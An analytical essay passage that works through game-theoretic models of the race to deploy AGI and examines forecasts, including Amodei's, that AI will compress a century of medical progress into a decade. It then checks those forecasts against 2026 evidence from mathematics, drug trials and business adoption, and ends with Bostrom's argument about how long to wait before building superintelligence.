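The model compares going first with waiting. *V* is the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, if it is safe, and *I* is the cost of deploying it. *D* is the loss to each player if the system causes a global catastrophe, whoever deployed it. π is the probability that the system is safe. Tan also allows the second player a share of the prize, *S*, but expects it to be close to zero, so we can treat it as zero for now.

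The player who deploys first, the leader, can expect

*L* = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the follower can expect

*F* = −(1 − π)*D*

The follower pays nothing and wins nothing, but a catastrophe hits it just as hard. Going first is better whenever *L* exceeds *F*. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels:

*L* − *F* = π*V* − *I*

A player therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Making the catastrophe ten times worse makes both options worse by the same amount, so it does not change which one the player prefers.

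In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire expects to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about zero and no terms cancel. The threshold for a first strike is then (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A more destructive war raises that threshold.

With π back in its original meaning, the same expression gives what Tan calls the survival threshold, the prize at which deploying AGI becomes better than nobody deploying it. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes between *I*/π and the survival threshold, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan places Washington and Beijing in this region today, arguing that both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

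The suicide region is (1 − π)*D*/π wide, so it grows with *D*. In Proposition 3, Tan subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, which gives the width the wrong sign, but the region still grows with *D* after the correction. A larger *D* turns more of the deployments these players would have made anyway into bad bets, but it doesn't make them deploy in any new cases.

### The saviour premium

Now suppose a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Write π_self for the chance that its own system is safe and π_rival for the chance that the rival's is. The catastrophe terms no longer match, and the comparison becomes

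*L* − *F* = π_self·*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium, the value of keeping a less safe rival from deploying. This term brings *D* back into the calculation, but as a reason for the lab to hurry.

Take *I* = 10, π_self = 0.8 and π_rival = 0.6. The table gives the prize *V* above which each statement holds.

| | *D* = 20 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab deploys first, thinking its rival equally safe | 12.5 | 12.5 |
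| The lab deploys first, thinking its rival less safe | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| Deployment is worth its risk | 17.5 | 37.5 |

Because the threshold is negative, the lab would deploy even a system with no commercial value. If it deployed, it would lose 10 and face a 20% chance of losing another 100, for an expected loss of 30. If it waited, it would face a 40% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 40. In this model, the lab most worried about catastrophe has the strongest reason to rush, as long as it also thinks it is the safer one.

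Tan is pessimistic about "warning shots", limited disasters that many people expect would frighten developers into cooperating. If such a disaster only raised everyone's estimate of *D*, equally safe players would carry on as before, and players who thought themselves safer than their rivals would speed up. But a real accident would probably also change labs' estimates of π. A lab that lowered its estimate of its own safety from 0.8 to 0.6, and left its estimate of its rival unchanged, would lose the whole premium.

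### What a near date changes

Tan ties safety to time with the formula

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how quickly that research pays off. With λ = 0.2 a year, two years of work give a 0.33 chance of a safe system and ten years give 0.86.

With *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, equally safe players who deploy after two years do so for any prize above about 30, but deployment is worth the risk only for prizes above about 234. After ten years, the two thresholds are about 12 and 27. Players require a larger prize when the date is near because they will probably not get to enjoy it. The suicide region, which lies between the two thresholds, is also about 13 times as wide at two years as at ten.

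The effect on the saviour premium is less obvious. Tan gives both players the same λ, but a simple extension lets one lab learn faster than the other. Suppose the careful lab has λ = 0.3 and its rival 0.1. The gap between their chances of building a safe system is 0.05 if they deploy after three months, 0.38 after five years and 0.13 after twenty. It peaks at about five and a half years, because the careful lab needs time to build a lead and its rival later catches up.

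A very near date therefore weakens the case for the safer lab. At three months, its system has a 7% chance of being safe, compared with 2% for its rival's, and with *D* = 100 the premium doesn't cover the cost of deployment. A lab could fairly reply that safety research began years ago, so the time shouldn't be counted from today. It is uncertain how much of that research carries over, especially if Anthropic is right that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.

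The extension also implies a limit on how early a careful lab can deploy and still be safer than its rival. A lab that learns three times as fast can deploy in a third of the time at the same risk. If its rival would deploy in five years with a 0.39 chance of safety, the careful lab reaches the same chance at 20 months. If it has to deploy sooner than that to win, the world would be safer if it lost.

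### A rival who might hold back

Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, because the race is already under way. Much of the result depends on this assumption, as another extension shows. In that extension, if the lab waits, the rival deploys with probability *q* and otherwise nobody deploys, so waiting is worth −*q*(1 − π_rival)*D*.

With *D* = 100 and the safety figures from the table, the lab's threshold becomes 37.5 − 50*q*. If the lab is certain that its rival will deploy, the threshold is −12.5, which is Tan's figure. If it thinks the rival has a 50% chance of deploying, the threshold is 12.5, the same as with no saviour premium. The lab deploys a worthless system only if it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to deploy.

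Doubt about whether a rival will deploy matters even more between equally safe players when the catastrophe is very large. If each has a 0.8 chance of building a safe system, a 10% chance that the rival holds back raises the threshold from 12.5 to 15 when *D* = 100, and to 37.5 when *D* = 1,000. The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold unless the rival is certain to deploy. Someone who thinks AGI could end humanity should therefore care a great deal about even a small chance that a rival will hold back.

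Trust plays a similar part in *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). When the risk is high, each of the two firms in their model prefers to stop if the other stops too. But each suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm gains by changing alone) ends in disaster with certainty. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Tan's players have no trust, so they behave like the most suspicious firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

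In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the assumption. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to, and because racing may itself provoke a rival to race. They mainly argue that the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They start with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, of which only the order matters, and revise them in three steps.

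| What happens | Payoff to a country in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

The revised game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A lab now does best to hold back if its rival does, but it still does best to race if its rival races.

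The three revisions don't affect the game equally. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum spend much of the paper on the dangers of a race, including nuclear instability, and lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 1 is better than the 0 a side gets by holding back while its rival races. It changes because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else and expect gains from cooperation. They leave open how likely that cooperation is, so the part of their argument that changes the game most is also the least developed. They also note that extinction might be far worse than a rival's domination. If racing together were worse than being left behind, holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

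Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that two firms can also restrain each other without an agreement. Each firm can change its speed at any time, and both face disaster when the more advanced one gets too far ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. When the shared risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both possible, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. This is the reverse of Tan's result. In Tan's model a player who waits loses for good, while here a firm can slow down, let its rival catch up and then advance alongside it. Pacing depends on the firms seeing each other's progress, so at intermediate risk, a long enough delay before a firm's internal models become public can make it unsustainable.

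### A prize for the winner alone

Tan's other strong assumption is that second place is worth almost nothing. If the follower gets a share *S* of the prize, equally safe players deploy only when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). An even split makes that threshold infinite, because neither player gains by going first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect that the leader would not win a total victory. A lead of one step in capability may not be enough to dominate rivals. Rivals can also steal a model or copy it from its outputs, and a country that feared permanent defeat might sabotage the leader's data centres. If these arguments are right, the pressure to deploy first is weaker than Tan supposes, even without any agreement to share.

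Tan proposes two ways to relieve the pressure. One is a "windfall clause", which would redistribute the profits of AGI. The other is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. In a winner-takes-all race, a deposit of 2*D* would align the leader's incentives with the two players' combined interests. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, though a smaller one would still help.

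But Tan derives these remedies for players who think each other equally safe. With *D* = 100 and the earlier safety figures, a lab offered an even split still prefers to deploy, because *L* − *F* is 0.1*V* + 10, which is positive for any prize *V*. Sharing the prize removes the greed but not the fear of a careless rival. A lab that thinks itself safest also needs evidence that its rival is safe, or a way to stop both labs from deploying.

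It is hard to measure how much of a race comes from the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that complete the final stretch of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a rule binding all of them. The labs race partly to win and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. The contest to win accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. These figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about real labs, because Gan set the strength of the contest to produce the racing speed the model assumes.

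### When labs choose how careful to be

In Tan's game, players choose whether to go first, but not how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) lets each team choose its level of safety. A team has capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system is safe with probability *s*. A safe system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* stands for "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

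Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*, the second team gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader has no need to cut further.

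In this model, a worse catastrophe does make teams more careful. Converting Tan's payoffs to the same scale, and leaving out *I*, gives *e* = *V*/(*V* + *D*). As *D* grows, a rival's success looks better by comparison, so enmity falls. For two teams with a prize of 20 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster falls from 42% at *D* = 20 to 16% at *D* = 100. The cancellation effect assumes that players have already settled how safe their systems are, but labs are still making that choice.

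Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger. With two teams at maximum enmity and the same spread of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps, but their firms can respond to each other's restraint. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Information about rivals is therefore more useful when labs can still change course.

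People may not calculate in either of these ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A short game can't reproduce the stakes at a frontier lab, but the result is a reason to worry about the labs in second and third place as well as the leader.

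### Beliefs that cannot all be true

At most one lab can be the safest. Suppose two labs each put their own chance of building a safe system at 0.8 and the other's at 0.6, while the true chance for both is 0.6. With *D* = 100, each would deploy whatever the size of the prize, because it believes the other's system would be more dangerous. The saviour premium would be imaginary because neither lab is safer, and the risk of catastrophe would be 40%, twice what the winner expected.

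Tan says the premium formalises the unilateralist's curse, an idea from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members mean well, the one who most overestimates the action's value will be the one to act. Suppose an action has a true value of −1 and each person's estimate has a typical error of 1. One person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile, but with four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

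The two ideas are less alike than Tan suggests. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action's value doesn't depend on who takes it, while the saviour premium depends entirely on who deploys. But the curse still applies to a lab's estimate of its own safety. The labs most willing to deploy will tend to be those that overrate their own safety, so a lab about to deploy has reason to suspect that it has overrated itself. In the example with *D* = 100, correcting for this by lowering π_self from 0.8 to 0.7 would halve the premium.

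Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or act only when their estimate meets a higher threshold. They admit that the historical record is mixed, since mavericks who ignored everyone else have often done good.

One of their cases resembles the labs' situation. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. By then he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In Tan's terms, he had put π_rival too low and π_self too high, and both mistakes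 made the premium look larger than it was.

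## How a near date becomes a forecast of a century's progress in a decade

Tan's model represents the prize for building AGI as a single variable, *V*. The fullest public account of what that prize might include is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024. He predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists, so anyone who thinks it is close can put a date on the forecast.

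### The argument of *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei describes powerful AI, with its millions of fast copies, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks what it could do varies by field. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that more intelligence helps little in a field that is short of something else, just as hiring more pilots helps little in an air force that is short of planes. He rejects both the view that such AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because data and social factors set the pace.

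He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do.
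- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would not override them.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Over time he expects intelligence to find ways around most of these, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with experiments on cells.

Amodei bases his claim of a tenfold speed-up on how biology advances. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing or mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times faster. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful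 projects are often small and cheap, and most don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them at once.

These observations don't all point to a shortage of intelligence. Someone who makes several discoveries may be unusually clever, but may also have unusually good equipment and funding. The inventor of mRNA vaccines was already clever enough to make them, but Amodei himself cites them as a discovery that came late because other scientists didn't support the work.

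His next step, that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from these discoveries, is weaker because the rest can follow slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. Ten times as many discoveries of that kind would eventually bring many more treatments, but would not by themselves shorten the eleven years between discovery and approval.

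Amodei does allow for a fixed delay. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both average at least 100 years of progress per year, but the delay explains why he treats them differently. If progress runs *r* times as fast as today after an initial delay of *d* years, then *T* years bring *r*(*T* − *d*) years' worth. With *r* = 125 and *d* = 2, ten years bring 1,000 years of progress, but the first year brings none. At the tenfold rate, the same delay leaves 80 years of progress in ten years and only 30 in five, so the five-year end of his forecast requires either a higher rate or hardly any delay.

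### What the compressed century would contain

Amodei's list of benefits that AI would make possible includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to 150. He warns that the list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

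He supports several of these by extending past trends, but the trend for cancer doesn't quite reach his figure. He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. Part of the past fall also came from people quitting smoking, which faster laboratory work would not have sped up.

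The past trend in lifespan supports the forecast even less. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but Amodei acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Doubling it again would mean slowing ageing. He points out that some turtles live for 200 years and that drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. In a footnote he adds that people may not know within the forecast's 5 to 10 years whether they have succeeded. This understates the delay, since a 70-year-old who took a drug to slow ageing in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2115.

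He is less confident about poor countries. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest of them within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for their economies is 20% annual growth, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. The best precedent he offers is the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level.

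In notes on the essay, Lockwood objects that existing medicine has still not reached much of the world, and that no AI can predict human behaviour that is inherently unpredictable. The first objection is stronger, because a cure discovered by AI would have to pass through the same clinics and supply chains that already fail to deliver cheap drugs. Amodei hopes some cures will avoid this problem by being much easier to distribute, as a malaria vaccine that works after one dose would be.

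### How the condition became a date

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that the health benefits might arrive "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline. That allowed about two years for powerful AI to appear and 5 to 10 more for it to produce the benefits, which put them between late 2031 and late 2036. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". The dates are the same, but the sentence no longer mentions powerful AI, and a reader has to follow a link to the earlier essay to learn that the forecast depends on it.

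Leaving it out makes sense only if powerful AI is already here or about to arrive. His most recent forecast is for about 2027 or 2028, which would move the window, five to ten years later, to between 2032 and 2038. If powerful AI came in 2032, the window would be 2037 to 2042.

A promise with a date also combines two uncertain claims. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance that it would lead to cures for most major diseases by late 2036. The chance of getting the cures this way is then 24%. Someone who feels sure that powerful AI is imminent puts the first number near 100%, which raises the chance of cures to nearly 40% and makes the promise more believable. But AI being near doesn't raise the second number and may even lower it, because an AI that arrives in 2027 has to work with the laboratories, hospitals and trial rules of 2027.

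### What other leaders promise

Hassabis has gone further than Amodei, whose forecast leaves room for some rare cancers and drug-resistant infections to survive. Asked in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, Hassabis said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so" (Business Today, 2025). He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of Google, and thinks that moving the search for drugs from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient" (Fortune, 2026). As of February 2026, the company's cancer drugs had not yet reached human trials, which it hoped to start by the end of the year.

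In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg says he expects people to have superintelligence "in the next few years". He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had aimed to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century. He now expects this "much sooner", though he gives no date. He suggests that patients' direct involvement will speed up clinical trials, but he doesn't explain how.

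Altman's claims are broader and looser. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he considered what would happen if AI allowed "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". That would be a speed-up of 10 or 120 times, and he was talking mainly about AI research. He also imagined that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. Amodei had used high-energy physics as his example of a field where more intelligence would help least. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was looking ahead to what comes after superintelligence.

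Four heads of large AI companies have predicted the end of most disease, though Altman's essay mentions cures only briefly, as a hope. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all expect very capable AI soon and all sell AI. Only Amodei explains at any length why biology would speed up by a particular amount.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade

The most careful argument for a general acceleration comes from outside the labs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, adds in a summary that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

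They use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α*S*^λ*A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is the amount of research effort and α is a constant. λ, which they set at 0.75, reflects how more researchers working at once duplicate more work. β, which they set at 2.4, reflects how ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Historically, research effort has grown by about 4% a year and technology by about 1.25%. To make technology advance ten times as fast, effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600, times today's level.

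MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than that. Their conservative case assumes that training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold each year, which makes it ten million times larger after a decade. In their model, this produces more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive case, effort grows by a factor of about a hundred trillion.

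The model assumes that research needs only thinking, when it also needs experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment very carefully, and that investors would have strong reason to build more laboratories. To allow for any remaining delay, they raise the effort required from about 1,000 times to 10,000 times, but this factor of ten is a guess and the result is sensitive to it. In a footnote, they try a harsher assumption, that extra researchers gradually run out of useful work while they wait for experiments to finish. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this assumption, especially if ideas also get harder to find. The forecast therefore depends more on how experiments limit research than on whether there are a million AI researchers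 or a billion.

Their claim is also about technology as a whole. In the model, a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5, so fitting it into ten years would require productivity to grow about 13% a year. They say this could happen even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This makes their forecast easier to defend, but it also means someone could accept it and still doubt Amodei's forecast about disease.

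AI researchers in general expect a longer wait. The median respondent to a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

A formula that engineers use for computers, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow parts of a job matter. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

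overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 70% of the work 100 times faster, the whole job goes 3.3 times faster. If that share is 90%, the job goes 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not speed up the job more than 3.3 times in the first case or 10 times in the second. For the whole job to go ten times faster, AI must make 91% of the work 100 times faster.

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US Food and Drug Administration's figures for human trials. Phase 1, which tests safety and dose, takes several months. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, takes between several months and two years. Phase 3, which compares the drug with the alternative in many more patients, takes one to four years. If Phase 1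 takes six months, Phases 2 and 3 take as long as these figures allow, and the regulator's review takes a year, then trials and review take 7.5 years, leaving 7.5 of the 15 years for everything before them.

The table assumes that AI does this earlier work 100 times faster, in about 27 days. The middle row uses the short end of each range and a six-month review. The last row uses Amodei's estimate that a very effective drug could get through in about a year.

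| Trials and review | Total time | Speed-up compared with 15 years | Full cycles in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 7.6 years | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.5 years | 2.6 years | 5.8 | 3 |
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 14 | 9 |

If Hassabis's "1,000 times" refers to speed, it would cut the 27 days to under three, and the patient would get the drug about 25 days sooner. When the patient gets the drug depends almost entirely on the trials. The last column matters because medicine advances partly by learning from one treatment before designing the next. Amodei says his forecast needs "a few tries", but a decade on the slow path allows only one.

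Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He is right about the size of trials, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, but those trials took place in a pandemic, when enough people caught the disease within months to show that the vaccines worked. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's must give it to healthy people and wait years to see who falls ill, however good the drug is. Amodei hopes that simulations and better laboratory models will reduce the need to wait, but regulators would first have to check the models' predictions against what happens to real patients, which also takes years for slow diseases.

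The formula leaves out one large source of progress, which is that better drugs fail fewer trials. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass phase 3, so only 6 or 7 in every 100 pass all three. An AI that could predict which drugs would pass would get roughly 15 times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, without shortening any of them. This seems a more promising route to Amodei's compressed century than speed, at least for the first decade.

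### Too optimistic or too cautious

Some sceptics think even that would not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises their view that the most brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production and into everyday practice. Amodei replies that medicine is unusual, because people generally use new treatments once regulators approve them, whereas nuclear power worked technically and still stalled. His answer is fair for rich countries but less convincing for growth in poor ones, where he admits that corruption and weak institutions get in the way.

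Others complain that Amodei's future is too tame. They question why AI would stay only somewhat smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. They say an AI that kept improving could design robots to run experiments around the clock and perhaps find ways past the limits on his list. MacAskill and Moorhouse are closer to this camp, and say that a century in a decade may well be an understatement. Amodei answers in two footnotes that he expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other limits will set the pace. He also says his forecast is close to the fastest change society could absorb without extreme turbulence. That is mostly a reason to want slower change rather than to expect it, and it would not restrain a government or company in a hurry.

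The two camps could agree that *s* in the formula will be huge, but they disagree about how much of the remaining work AI can take over, and how soon. Mathematics, medicine and the wider economy now offer some evidence.

### Evidence at the end of 2026

Progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science has already accelerated dramatically. In October OpenAI released AI proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and of L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computing with very little memory. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes both. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November, as did a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their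 size, is exactly 9/4. Decades of research had lowered the known upper bound from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). On 4 December OpenAI added a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

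For these fields, "decades of progress in a year" is a reasonable description, and the progress came before powerful AI in Amodei's full sense. It shows that he was right about the value of intelligence in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work and *p* in the formula is therefore close to 1. A mathematician needs no patients or cell cultures, and proof-checking software can verify many results within hours.

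In medicine, by contrast, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that regulators expect to decide on in early 2027. Its developer used machine learning alongside physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the developer's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". In the drug's main trials, 69 to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo.

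Amodei expects an effect that large to make approval fast. Yet the developer identified the compound in 2020, so a decision in early 2027 will come more than six years later. Psoriasis is less urgent than a pandemic, and regulators might move faster for a cancer cure. Still, zasocitinib shows that a large effect alone isn't enough to get a drug from discovery to approval in a year.

Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, is a better test of AI's creativity, because AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026. Each patient takes the drug for a year, but the main results are not due until October 2029. Recruiting patients and analysing data must take up some of the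 other two years, and AI might shorten both tasks.

AI-designed drugs do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but Bilodeau notes that the advantage may not last into later trials. One prominent candidate, Verge Genomics's treatment for the nerve disease ALS, never got past an early trial. Even if every drug passed phase 1, the share getting through all three phases would rise only from 6 or 7% to between 8 and 10%. The large gains would have to come in phases 2 and 3, where researchers find out whether they were right about the biology.

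None of this is strong evidence against Amodei's forecast, because the drugs now in late trials come from the much weaker AI of several years ago, and the best models of 2026 have had no time to produce an approved drug. For the same reason, these drugs can't confirm the forecast.

AI's effect on the economy is also small so far. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing. These surveys don't measure productivity, but they suggest that businesses are still learning to use AI and that the economy is far from growing 13% a year.

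The proofs are good evidence that AI can come up with ideas that experts had missed for decades. That could help medicine, where some failures do come from wrong ideas about what causes a disease. But the proofs don't show how much of the time it takes to develop a cure is spent thinking. For comparison, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, enormously sped up one step in biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to match what it produced in one. If finding those shapes took 5% of the time needed to develop a drug, a figure chosen only for illustration, an 80-fold speed-up would shorten the whole process by just under 5%.

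The promise in Amodei's September essay can be checked before 2036. On the slow path, where trials and review take 7.5 years, a cure must enter human testing by early 2029 to reach patients by September 2036. On the fast path, where they take 2.5 years, it can enter testing as late as early 2034. If by 2029 there has been neither a surge of promising drugs entering trials nor a large cut in the length of trials, the promise will already be in doubt.

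## How expected benefits become a reason not to wait

If AGI will soon cure most diseases, then everyone who dies before it arrives might have been saved if it had come sooner. People who expect Amodei's compressed century can therefore argue that caution also leads to deaths, and that anyone who wants to wait should explain what waiting would achieve.

### The price of a year

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose AGI would end death, and the choice is between deploying it now and deploying it in a year. During the year's delay, 60 million people would die, or 0.75% of everyone alive, while extinction would kill all 8 billion. The delay therefore saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The exact threshold is a little lower, because deploying now would save those 60 million people only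 if the AGI worked. At a 20% risk of extinction, the threshold is 0.6 points.

Safety research could far exceed that threshold or fall well short of it. If the risk is 20% and a year's work removes a tenth of it, waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and is well worth it. At the same rate, a 2% risk would fall by only 0.2 points.

The calculation assumes that only people now alive count, and that the benefits arrive immediately and reach everyone. It also treats a life saved from disease as equal to a life lost to extinction, although most people who die are old. If cures gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from everyone, the threshold would fall to 0.19 points. The argument therefore depends mostly on the hope of ending ageing, which is much more ambitious than curing the diseases that kill people today.

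### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper surprised many readers because he had spent much of his career warning about human extinction and had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. A patient with severe heart disease can expect to live for some months without an operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but it might also give many more years of good health. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because 170,000 people die every day. He replies to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that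 everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

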